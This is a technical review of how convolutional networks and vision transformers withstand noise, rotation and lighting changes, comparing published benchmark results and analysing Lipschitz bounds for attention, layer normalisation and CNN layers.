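Computer graphics artists use procedural noise to imitate clouds, marble or wood. A short formula generates it from a few parameters, such as scale, direction and the number of layers. Perlin noise, for instance, blends random gradients across a grid and can add finer grids on top. Unlike Gaussian noise, it concentrates its energy in a limited band of frequencies, and neighbouring pixels change together.

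Averaging protects much less against patterned noise than against Gaussian noise. Averaging over a 16 × 16 patch reduces Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.006. Broad stripes with the same pixel distance and four cycles across the picture still have a typical size of 0.087 after averaging, about 14 times as much. Patterned noise is also easier to exploit. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers can vary a few parameters until one pattern causes errors on many pictures, and this may work even on a classifier that scores well on Gaussian noise.

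Noise may also affect only part of a picture, as when dirt covers a corner of the lens. In a ViT, a damaged 16 × 16 patch becomes one of 196 tokens, and the attention mechanism can give that token little weight. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that ViTs withstood naturally corrupted patches better than CNNs did. ViTs did worse than CNNs when an attacker had optimised the patches, because such patches can draw the model's attention.

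### Gaussian noise across 1,174 networks

To find out which design choices matter, Kim, Kawano and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of all 1,174 pre-trained classifiers in timm, a public library of image networks, with and without Gaussian noise. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or a pixel distance of roughly 78 to 171 before clipping. For networks that differ in one respect, they then compared how many places each rose or fell in the accuracy ranking when noise was added.

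They conclude from these comparisons that larger patches and lower resolution make ViTs more robust. The table shows five versions of the base-size ViT, all trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset and then on ImageNet.

| Patch size, image size | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Points lost | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 224 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | up 27 |
| 16, 224 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | up 65 |
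| 32, 224 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | up 327 |
| 16, 384 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 15.1 | down 79 |
| 32, 384 | 83.4 | 63.7 | 19.6 | down 25 |

The version with 32-pixel patches climbs the most places in the ranking but loses more accuracy than the versions with smaller patches at the same image size. The change in rank is misleading because the 8-pixel version starts in 145th place and can climb at most 144 places, while the 32-pixel version starts in 719th. Kim, Kawano and colleagues list nine pairs of ViTs that have neighbouring patch sizes and are otherwise identical. In all nine, the ViT with larger patches is less accurate on noisy pictures. Smaller patches are therefore the better choice for noisy images, whatever the ranking. The rotation results also favoured smaller patches.

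The evidence on resolution is stronger. In all twelve pairs of networks that differ only in image size, the one using larger images loses more accuracy points when noise is added. Its accuracy on noisy images isn't always lower, though, because it is usually more accurate on clean images.

The argument for larger patches is that averaging more pixels removes more noise. If a filter averages k × k pixels, the energy of independent noise in its output falls as 1/k², so increasing k from 16 to 32 cuts it to a quarter. Kim, Kawano and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any filter that suppresses high frequencies strongly enough, but a trained patch embedding contains hundreds of filters, and some may not. Larger patches also average away some of the picture, and the proof doesn't cover that loss. In ResNet-50s trained from scratch on five small datasets, larger first-layer filters raised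 accuracy on noisy pictures, so the benefit may be real for CNNs.

In a flat area of a feature map, average pooling over a 3 × 3 window cuts the variance of independent noise to a ninth and adds no bias. Max pooling keeps the highest value, so noise with standard deviation σ makes its output too high by about 1.5σ on average, and its mean squared error is about 23 times that of average pooling. Replacing ResNet-50's max pooling with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy images in all five datasets, from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft and from 41.8% to 49.3% for pets, but by less than one percentage point for birds.

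### CLIP's input normalisation and the 1.91 factor

Kim, Kawano and colleagues also use a Lipschitz bound to explain why CLIP's vision transformers tended to fall in the ranking under noise. They point to the fixed numbers by which a classifier divides the pixel values before its first layer. CLIP divides by about 0.27, 0.26 and 0.28 for red, green and blue, while many supervised ViTs divide by 0.5. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the network after this step, and σ_min is the smallest of the three divisors, then for any added noise η

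change in output ≤ L · ‖η / σ‖ ≤ (L / σ_min) · ‖η‖

If L is finite and the same in each case, the bound for CLIP's constants is 0.5 / 0.2613 = 1.91 times as large as the bound for a constant of 0.5. For the usual ImageNet constants, the smallest of which is 0.224, the bound is 2.23 times as large as the bound for 0.5.

To test this, they fine-tuned the same pre-trained networks with each set of constants and added noise to the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent on noisy photographs of pets:

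| Network | Divisor 0.5 (bound × 1) | CLIP constants (× 1.91) | ImageNet constants (× 2.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT, OpenAI's weights | 77.3 | 70.2 | 58.4 |
| CLIP ViT, weights trained on LAION-2B | 75.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet-21k | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

For all six CLIP networks tested on pets, accuracy follows the order that the bound suggests. For the two supervised ViTs, accuracy differs by about a point or less, although the bound changes by the same factors. The constants may also affect how well fine-tuning works. Dividing by 0.5 raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP network on clean pet pictures from 91.9% to 93.2%, which a limit on the response to noise can't explain.

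Across separately trained networks, the measured accuracies don't follow the bound. The original ViT-B/16, which divides its inputs by 0.5, lost 20.9 points on noisy ImageNet pictures, while a CLIP version of the same size lost only 15.1, although its constants are worse under the bound. The two networks' values of L can differ by far more than a factor of 1.91. Training can also cancel the effect of the divisor, because a first layer with weights half as large gives the same output when its inputs are twice as large.

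The bound also has to allow for the worst possible direction of change, which random noise is very unlikely to take. The noise in the pet experiment had a pixel distance of at least 39 before clipping, about the same as a brightness offset of 0.1, so a certificate against it would need a Lipschitz constant about as small as the one needed for that offset.

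## Are vision transformers steadier than CNNs when training is comparable?

A large modern CNN and a transformer with the same size and pre-training data differ by at most 1.3 percentage points on four test sets of unusual pictures. Much of the large lead that older comparisons found for transformers came from differences in training or from higher clean accuracy. A small transformer still beats a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C when both are trained with the same recipe. Researchers have since closed that gap by redesigning the CNN, without adding attention.

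### What has to match

Training data matters because a set of 13 million pictures contains more examples of odd lighting and tilted objects than a set of 1.3 million. Augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures, can include the same changes used in the test. For example, RandAugment, a common part of transformer training, rotates pictures and changes their brightness and contrast.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, is harder to equalise. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) switched a ResNet-50 from SGD, the usual optimiser for CNNs, to AdamW, the usual one for transformers, and its error on ImageNet-C rose from 56.9% to 59.3%. Transformers tend to do badly with SGD. Training both networks identically can therefore handicap one of them, but if they are trained differently, any difference in results may come from the training.

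Model size is also ambiguous. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists two large ViTs with about 305 million weights each, but the one with 16-pixel patches does four times as much arithmetic as the one with 32-pixel patches.

Clean accuracy can create a robustness gap all by itself. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested classifiers on generated pictures at six strengths of change, starting from zero. Two of the networks, both trained on ImageNet alone, scored as follows:

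| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged pictures | Strongest change | Average over six strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 72 | 85 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 69 | 81 |

Both networks lose an average of 6 points of accuracy when the pictures are changed. The CNN's average accuracy on changed pictures is 4 points higher than the transformer's, but it also leads by 4 points on unchanged pictures, so to the nearest point, the difference in clean accuracy explains the whole gap.

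Subtraction is only a rough correction, because a one-point difference in clean accuracy need not match a one-point difference on altered pictures. Across 16 ImageNet-trained networks, Dünkel and colleagues found that it corresponded to a difference of 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the type and strength of the alteration. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy avoids this problem, but those networks may differ in size.

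### The early case for transformers

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with 86 to 632 million weights to ResNets with 23 to 965 million. Each network was pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (ten times larger) or Google's JFT-300M (300 million images), then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs did worse on ImageNet-C than ResNets of similar size, and making them larger didn't help. When trained on ImageNet-21k, most ViTs did better than the ResNets, and with JFT-300M their lead grew. Accuracy on clean images generally predicted accuracy on altered ones, so the extra data may have helped largely by making the ViTs better classifiers overall.

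They also searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 16 pixels. ViTs with 16-pixel patches held up about as well as ResNets of comparable size, while those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. This is better evidence about rotation than the 18-network GeoRobust comparison, which mixed training recipes.

Paul and Chen made the strongest early case that vision transformers are steadier. They compared a ViT-L/16 with BiT, a somewhat larger ResNet, both trained on ImageNet-21k. Clean accuracy was similar, at 85.2% for the ViT and 84.7% for BiT, but the ViT's mean corruption error was 45.5, compared with 58.3 for BiT. On ImageNet-P, whose sequences include small rotations and brightness changes, the ViT's flip rate was 33% of AlexNet's, and BiT's was 50% of AlexNet's.

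They credited attention and pre-training. But both networks were pre-trained on the same data, so the data can't explain the gap between them, and they differed in several ways besides attention. The ViT was trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, while BiT was trained with SGD and no dropout. The two also normalise their features differently.

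### One recipe for both

Bai and colleagues tried to remove such differences by training a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet alone. The models have 25 and 22 million weights, respectively, and reached almost equal clean accuracy after 100 epochs (passes through the data).

The transformer's advantage against attacks disappeared after changes to ResNet-50's activation function or training. The researchers first trained both networks on worst-case changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, then attacked them with changes of the same size. DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 32.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, raised its accuracy to 40.3% as well. In a separate attack that pasted textured patches onto pictures, normally trained DeiT-S scored 47.7% and normally trained ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. ResNet-50 rose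 to 52.4% after training with RandAugment and CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another.

On ImageNet-C the transformer stayed ahead:

| Network and training | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CNN recipe | 100 | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, transformer recipe | 100 | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 100 | 75.7 | 52.3 |
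| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50, transformer recipe | 300 | 78.1 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101, transformer recipe | 300 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.9 | 42.8 |

Bai and colleagues label the last column mCE, but it is probably the plain error rate, without dividing by AlexNet's error rate. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57.9 here and 76.7 on the original mCE scale, so these figures aren't comparable with Paul and Chen's.

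In their experiments, the best training recipe cut the gap by more than half, from 9.9 points to 4.3, even though it lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Training therefore plays a larger role than they suggest when they conclude that recipes are not the key to the gap. In the 300-epoch runs, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 7.5 points but leads ResNet-101, which matches DeiT-S in clean accuracy, by only 3.0. ResNet-101 has twice as many weights as DeiT-S, so these comparisons can match the models on size or clean accuracy, but not both.

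The remaining gap seems to come from the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's outputs had an error of 54.2, compared with 48.0 for its teacher. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, compared with 55.6 for its teacher. Each student's error was closer to the usual error for its own architecture than to its teacher's.

### The same gap without attention

Vision transformers differ from CNNs in much more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a series of CNNs with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and about as much computation as DeiT-S. They then added transformer features one at a time, but not attention.

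The largest gain came from changing the first layer. In one CNN, replacing the usual overlapping filters with a convolution that reads separate 16 × 16 patches, as a ViT does, cut error on ImageNet-C from 47.7 to 42.5, just below DeiT-S's 42.8. Clean accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 77.9%. The final design also has larger filters and fewer ReLU and normalisation layers. Its ImageNet-C error was 42.3, and it beat DeiT-S by about 4 points on sketches and on other artistic renditions.

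Whether removing layers helps depends on which ones are removed. Keeping only the first of three ReLUs in each block lowered one network's error from 47.7 to 46.4, but keeping only the third raised it to 59.5. The researchers also chose among designs using the same test sets they used for the final scores, which probably makes the winning design look slightly better than it is, so a half-point lead on ImageNet-C is best treated as a tie.

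Larger patches helped these CNNs, whereas ViTs with smaller patches coped better with noise and rotation. Differences in computation may explain the conflict. Wang, Bai and colleagues added layers to offset the computation that larger patches save. In a ViT, halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens, so the networks with smaller patches also do far more computation.

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), Pinto, Torr and Dokania objected that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by shortening its training and removing some of its regularisation. They instead compared released networks, each trained with its own best recipe and all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The closest match is between ConvNeXt-L, a CNN with 196 million weights, and Swin-L, a transformer with 195 million.

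| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 50.1 | 48.9 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 58.2 | 59.5 |

ConvNeXt leads the original ViT-B/16 by far more, 19 points on ImageNet-R, but that comparison is less useful. The ViT scored only 78.0% on clean pictures, 6 points below the figure Paul and Chen give for a ViT-B/16 with the same pre-training data.

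Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention makes a network use more of the image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they randomised one half at a time. Nearly every network stayed above 99% accuracy when the photographs were randomised, but all fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were. Both CNNs and transformers had learned the digit, which was the easier half, and ignored the photograph. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, with 96% accuracy when the photographs were randomised and 53% when the digits were.

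These results remove the main reason to expect attention to protect against changes in lighting, rotation or noise, which was that networks with attention had looked more robust in general. However, none of the results measure the effects of those changes.

### Rankings that change with strength

*CNS-Bench* brings the comparison up to newer networks and varies the strength of each change. The pictures come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For every class and type of change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a set of adjustments to the generator's weights:

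adjusted weights = original weights + s · adjustment

For example, raising s adds snow while the object roughly keeps its shape. The 14 changes, eight of style and six of weather, cover 100 ImageNet classes. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed their class, but human checkers found that about 1% of the remaining pictures still didn't.

The next table compares networks of broadly similar size trained only on ImageNet. DeiT3 has essentially the same design as ViT-B/16 but a newer training recipe. In the last two columns, lower is better and AlexNet scores 1.

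| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at strongest change (%) | Error | Error added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 89 | 73 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 93 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 69 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 79 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

ConvNeXt beats the older ViT on every measure and does worse than DeiT3 only on added error. DeiT3 is steadier in the sense that it loses less accuracy when the images are changed, but it starts from a lower score. Averaged over all 14 changes, ConvNeXt is at least as accurate as DeiT3 at every strength.

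Training affects these figures more than the choice between the two best designs. The added error of one ViT-B/16 design ranges from 0.93 after ordinary training on ImageNet to 0.64 after DINO, which first trains on the same images without labels. That range is almost four times the gap between ConvNeXt and DeiT3. Larger DeiT3 networks also did better, but this advantage disappeared when Dünkel and colleagues corrected for the networks' higher accuracy on clean images.

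For painting style, the older ViT did best at weak strengths and fell behind at strong ones. As an example of how rankings can swap, network A might misclassify 10 of 100 pictures under a weak change and 20 under a strong one, while network B misclassifies 2 and 42. B would then be 8 points more accurate under the weak change and 22 points less accurate under the strong one. A single average across strengths hides this swap, and a test at one strength can favour either network.

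In practice, the strengths at which networks fail are distributed differently for different image changes. Snow covers an object gradually, so errors build up slowly. With cartoon style, many networks fail abruptly at a medium strength, possibly because they start predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. With painting style, ConvNeXt's failures jump at that strength, while DeiT3's rise gradually. Dünkel and colleagues also saw rankings change with strength for ImageNet-C's contrast reduction, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

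### Do transformers learn less sensitive functions?

A more theoretical argument for transformers concerns functions of yes-or-no inputs. The sensitivity of such a function at a given set of input values is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped individually. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights are far more likely than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, to have low sensitivity.

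Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, connect this to robustness. Keep each input with probability ρ and otherwise replace it at random. If S is the function's highest sensitivity at any input, then

probability that the answer changes ≤ ½ · (1 − ρ^(S²))

With ρ = 0.9, the limit is 17% for S = 2 and 41% for S = 4. They also prove that a simplified transformer is weakly biased toward low-sensitivity functions. The proof covers only binary inputs and attention without softmax, so the evidence for photographs comes from experiments.

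The image test adds strong Gaussian noise to one patch at a time and measures how often the predicted class changes, averaged over patches and training images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same optimiser to similar training accuracy. The prediction changed for 36.7% of patches in DenseNet-121 and 8.3% in ResNet-18, both CNNs, but for only 0.5% and 0.1% in two ViTs. ConvMixer, which applies convolutions to image patches, also had a rate of 8.3%, so using patches doesn't by itself explain the ViTs' low rates. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, with 3.4% for a ConvNeXt and 1.9% for a ViT-L/16, and those networks were not trained the same way.

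The single-patch test favours transformers because a ViT can give one damaged patch little weight, which doesn't help when the whole picture changes. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the entire picture, ResNet-18 changed its answer 1.7% of the time and the ViT 0.8%, so the ViT's advantage shrank from sixteenfold to twofold. They prefer the single-patch test because it separates the architectures better, but that is a poor reason to use it for predicting behaviour under lighting or rotation, which alter nearly every patch together. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also proposes replacing one-at-a-time tests with noise on all inputs.

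The ViTs beat both CNNs on almost all of CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, including several weather and digital corruptions. To test for a causal link, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ViT with extra noise, which lowered its sensitivity and improved its scores, mainly on noise and blur. Training on noise would be expected to improve results on noise. The gain on blur is more interesting, but it doesn't show that low sensitivity caused the original ViT's lead over CNNs.

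Lower sensitivity isn't always an advantage. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that transformers trained on noisy yes-or-no inputs can learn a function simpler than the true one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that more complex models tended to be more resistant to most of the attacks tested, and that steering a ViT-B/16 towards more complex functions improved its resistance to four of them.

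Nor does a low flip rate imply a small Lipschitz constant, since large margins can hide steep changes in the logits.

### Architecture, training and what remains open

Differences in training explain the gap between CNNs and ViTs on pasted patches and most of the variation among ViTs with the same design. The tests with shuffled pictures showed that training also changes how much a CNN depends on local shape.

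Some of DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C remains under every training recipe tried, so architecture accounts for part of it. Changing the CNN's first layer, filter size and arrangement of ReLU and normalisation layers is enough to close the remaining gap. Attention may also provide the same benefit, but no experiment here shows that it is necessary.

The evidence suggests that CNNs and vision transformers are about equally steady under rotation. Trained CNNs and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in equivariance, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues' worst-case search gave a similar result when the patches were small. But neither comparison used the same training recipe for both architectures, so differences in training could be cancelling out a real effect of architecture.

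The comparison is least settled for lighting. Paul and Chen's ViTs did better than BiT on every corruption at its highest severity except contrast, and they left the reason for that exception to future research. The camera experiments can't explain it, because their strongest transformers were trained on far more images than their CNNs.

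## Do CNNs and vision transformers have a finite Lipschitz constant?

A standard CNN has a finite Lipschitz constant, even on inputs that don't resemble images. Self-attention alone does not, but a standard vision transformer normalises its tokens before each attention step, which gives the whole network a finite constant. That constant can be enormous, and the proofs that it exists often give no number for it.

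### The layers of a CNN

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes the usual argument for CNNs, which is to find a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiply these constants together.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Convolution | largest singular value of its matrix |
| ReLU | 1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
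| Max pooling, ResNet-50's overlapping 3 × 3 windows | 2 |
| Averaging a 7 × 7 feature map | 1/7 |
| Batch normalisation at test time | largest \|γ\| / √(v + ε) of any feature map |

A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels has a Lipschitz constant of about 2, because it can nearly double the size of its input, as it does for stripes one pixel wide. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two values further apart. GELU's constant is slightly higher because its slope exceeds 1 for some inputs, and Luo and colleagues list it as 1.13.

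Max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if each value belongs to one window. In ResNet-50 the windows overlap, and one value can be the maximum of four of them. Changing that value by δ then changes four outputs by δ each, which moves the layer's output a Euclidean distance of 2δ.

In batch normalisation, γ is a learned scale, v is the stored variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A feature map with γ = 1 and a stored variance of 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of about 10. A single map that barely varied in training can therefore set the constant for the whole layer.

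### Multiplying and adding constants

If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The actual maximum may be lower, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the second does the reverse. The product of their Lipschitz constants is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

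A residual block computes x + φ(x), where φ is the function computed by the layers that the shortcut skips. The block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks. If every φ had a constant of 1 and every shortcut left its input unchanged, the bound for the blocks together would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Luo and colleagues prove a general version for networks whose branches split and rejoin. They multiply the constants along each route from input to output and add up the products. The 16-block example has 65,536 routes, each with a product of 1, so the bound is again 65,536. This bound also ignores cancellation between branches. A block that learned φ(x) = −x/2 would halve every distance, but the rule only bounds its constant at 1.5.

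This argument doesn't apply to some CNNs, such as EfficientNet. EfficientNet computes a factor between 0 and 1 from the average of each feature map and multiplies the map by it. This multiplies inputs by functions of other inputs, so the slope is unbounded when the inputs are unbounded. The Lipschitz constant is finite when pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

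Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs, because its weights depend on the tokens.

Three tokens of one number each are enough to show why. Let them be 0, s and −s, with every weight matrix equal to 1, so that each token is its own query, key and value. Now change the first token from 0 to t and hold the others fixed. Its output is

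f(t) = (t·e^(t²) + s·e^(ts) − s·e^(−ts)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts))

At t = 0 all three scores are zero, each token gets a weight of 1/3, and the output is 0. The slope there is

f′(0) = 2s²/3 + 1/3

A fixed average would have a slope of 1/3. The other term, 2s²/3, is the variance of the three tokens and appears because the weights shift as t changes. The slope is 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100, and it keeps growing with s.

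Attention's output changes sharply when a token splits its weight about evenly between others that lie far apart. At s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two from 0 to 1 and −1. Their weights become 67% and 9%, and the output rises from 0 to 57.5. By t = 0.1, nearly all the weight is on s and the output is just under 100, so moving the token further barely changes it.

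Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't make attention's Lipschitz constant finite. Kim and colleagues also searched numerically for inputs where a trained attention layer has a steep slope, and the slope kept rising as the search went on.

"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" proposes a version of self-attention that does have a finite constant. It scores each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between them, and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, so they barely affect the output. In the example with s = 10, the slope falls from 67 to about 1. Standard ViTs keep the dot product, so a finite bound for them would need a different argument.

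### Layer normalisation limits the tokens

Pixel values between 0 and 1 produce bounded patch tokens, and each later layer turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. The slope of attention varies continuously, so it has a maximum on any closed, bounded set of tokens. If the other layers also have finite Lipschitz constants on their bounded inputs, the whole network has one.

Layer normalisation makes the argument stronger. For a token x, its output is

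LN(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Before the learned scale γ and offset β are applied, a normalised token has a Euclidean norm of at most the square root of its number of values, which is 27.7 for the 768 values in the base ViT. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that attention therefore receives tokens whose maximum size depends only on the normalisation's learned parameters.

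A standard ViT block adds attention(LN(x)) to x. If the ε in LayerNorm (LN) is positive, LayerNorm has a finite Lipschitz constant, and it keeps the tokens that attention receives within a fixed ball however large x is. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on that ball. The per-token network that follows consists of linear layers and GELU, which also have finite constants. A standard ViT with positive ε therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, even without the limit on pixel values.

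Kim and colleagues extend their negative result to "the standard Transformer", which seems to contradict this, but the original language transformer normalises after attention, so its first attention step receives token vectors of any size.

### Why ε matters

Without ε, layer normalisation isn't Lipschitz, or even continuous. A token with two values, δ and −δ, has mean 0 and standard deviation |δ|. Normalisation therefore gives (1, −1) for every positive δ and (−1, 1) for every negative δ, so the output jumps as δ crosses zero.

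With ε in the formula and γ = 1, the slope at zero is 1/√ε, which equals 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, a common setting in ViTs. Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalisation with ε is Lipschitz, with a bound that also scales as 1/√ε.

Trained networks probably stay far below that slope on photographs. For a token whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is about 2. Even a blank patch doesn't normally produce a token of equal values, since the network adds a position encoding that differs across the 768 values. But a guarantee has to cover every token that an allowed picture could produce, and ruling out tokens where the slope is steep takes a separate proof for each trained network.

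### A proof with a missing layer

Wang and Ruan (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem*, set out to prove that ViTs are Lipschitz, using the fact that their inputs lie between 0 and 1. They write out the Jacobian of attention for one head and one number per token, and observe that each of its terms is bounded if the tokens are bounded. They argue that the whole network is therefore Lipschitz, because its other layers are Lipschitz too.

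One term in their printed Jacobian has its factors in the wrong order. If z holds the tokens, P the attention weights and μ = Pz the outputs, they subtract P·diag(z)·diag(μ), but the correct term is diag(z)·diag(μ)·P. For tokens 0, 10 and −10, the printed formula gives −33 for the derivative of the first output with respect to the second token, but the correct value is 1/3. Both versions of the term are bounded when the tokens are bounded, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

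A bigger problem is that Wang and Ruan include layer normalisation in their definition of a ViT, but their proof treats a block as if it contained only attention and the per-token network. The theorem would be false without the ε in layer normalisation, because it covers any bounded set of tokens, including tokens whose values are all equal. With ε, the result on layer normalisation by Kim and colleagues supplies the missing step.

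So the conclusion holds for ViTs as people build them, but it departs less from the earlier negative result than Wang and Ruan suggest. Kim and colleagues had already noted that attention is Lipschitz on a closed, bounded set. They also warned that this is unhelpful if the constant is very large, and the later proof doesn't give a value for the constant.

Wang and Ruan measured slopes in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared ViTs with versions that replace attention with a one-dimensional convolution. They averaged the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian across layers and 500 images. The standard deviation is in brackets.

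| Blocks | Heads or parallel convolutions | With attention | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10.5 (4.1) | 9.3 (0.8) |
| 4 | 4 | 18.2 (11.7) | 9.2 (1.1) |
| 8 | 1 | 7.2 (1.5) | 6.4 (0.6) |
| 8 | 4 | 10.0 (2.7) | 6.7 (0.4) |

The average slopes differ by less than a factor of two, but the slopes with attention vary far more, as expected of a layer whose slope depends on its input. The true Lipschitz constants may be much higher than these measured slopes.

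### A bound that grows with the square root of the token count

Castin and colleagues do give a number. For one attention head and n tokens of length at most R, they prove

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices with the usual scaling, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. When the token vectors are long, the bound grows with the square of their length and the square root of the number of tokens.

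The base ViT has 196 patches and a class token, so n = 197. If ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1 and R = 27.7, the bound for a single head is about 37,000. Trained matrices will give a different figure.

The √n growth arises when every token puts all its weight on the same token. Moving that token by δ then moves all n outputs by δ, a total distance of √n · δ. If instead all tokens are identical and V leaves them unchanged, the slope is exactly 1. Castin and colleagues prove that the √n growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless n is extremely large. With V equal to the identity, the constant is then at least √(n − 1)/2, which is 7 for 197 tokens. Part of the large gap between 7 and 37,000 comes from token length, which has little effect on this lower bound.

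On ordinary text, the measured slope of attention in the language model BERT grew more slowly, roughly as n^(1/4). In a trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors. Both results come from text, so they are weak evidence about how attention behaves on images.

A ViT has a fixed number of tokens n at a given image size, so the bound's growth with n matters mainly when comparing patch sizes. Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raises n from 197 to 785 and doubles the bound if everything else stays the same. Yet the 8-pixel ViT lost slightly less accuracy under Gaussian noise than the 16-pixel one, so the attention bound is a poor guide to which of two networks is more stable.

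### Using the attention weights

The bound above has to allow for every arrangement of tokens within the ball. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, instead bound the slope at one particular input, using the attention weights that the network computes there:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖)

J is the Jacobian of one attention head, X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights and pᵢ is its i-th row. M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of softmax, which measures how easily the weights shift. Its norm is at most

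p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. If a token divides its attention equally between two others, this is 1/2. If it spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens, it is 0.005, and if it puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, it is 0.02. The slope of softmax is therefore small both when attention is spread out and when it is concentrated. Because the formula takes the maximum over rows, though, one undecided token is enough to raise the bound for the whole head.

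The three-token example allows a direct comparison. The "improved √n bound" is a second result by Yudin and colleagues, which doesn't use the attention weights. The "n² bound" is an older result that they quote.

| Tokens 0, s and −s | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slope | 67 | 6,667 |
| Bound from the attention weights | 134 | 13,334 |
| Improved √n bound | 348 | 34,643 |
| Original √n bound | 625 | 62,450 |
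| n² bound | 4,800 | 480,000 |

The bound from the attention weights is only twice the actual slope here. Yudin and colleagues found that it was also tighter than the earlier bounds in a real network, across all heads and layers of a ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet images with 196 tokens each. Their estimate of the softmax slope was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best older formula.

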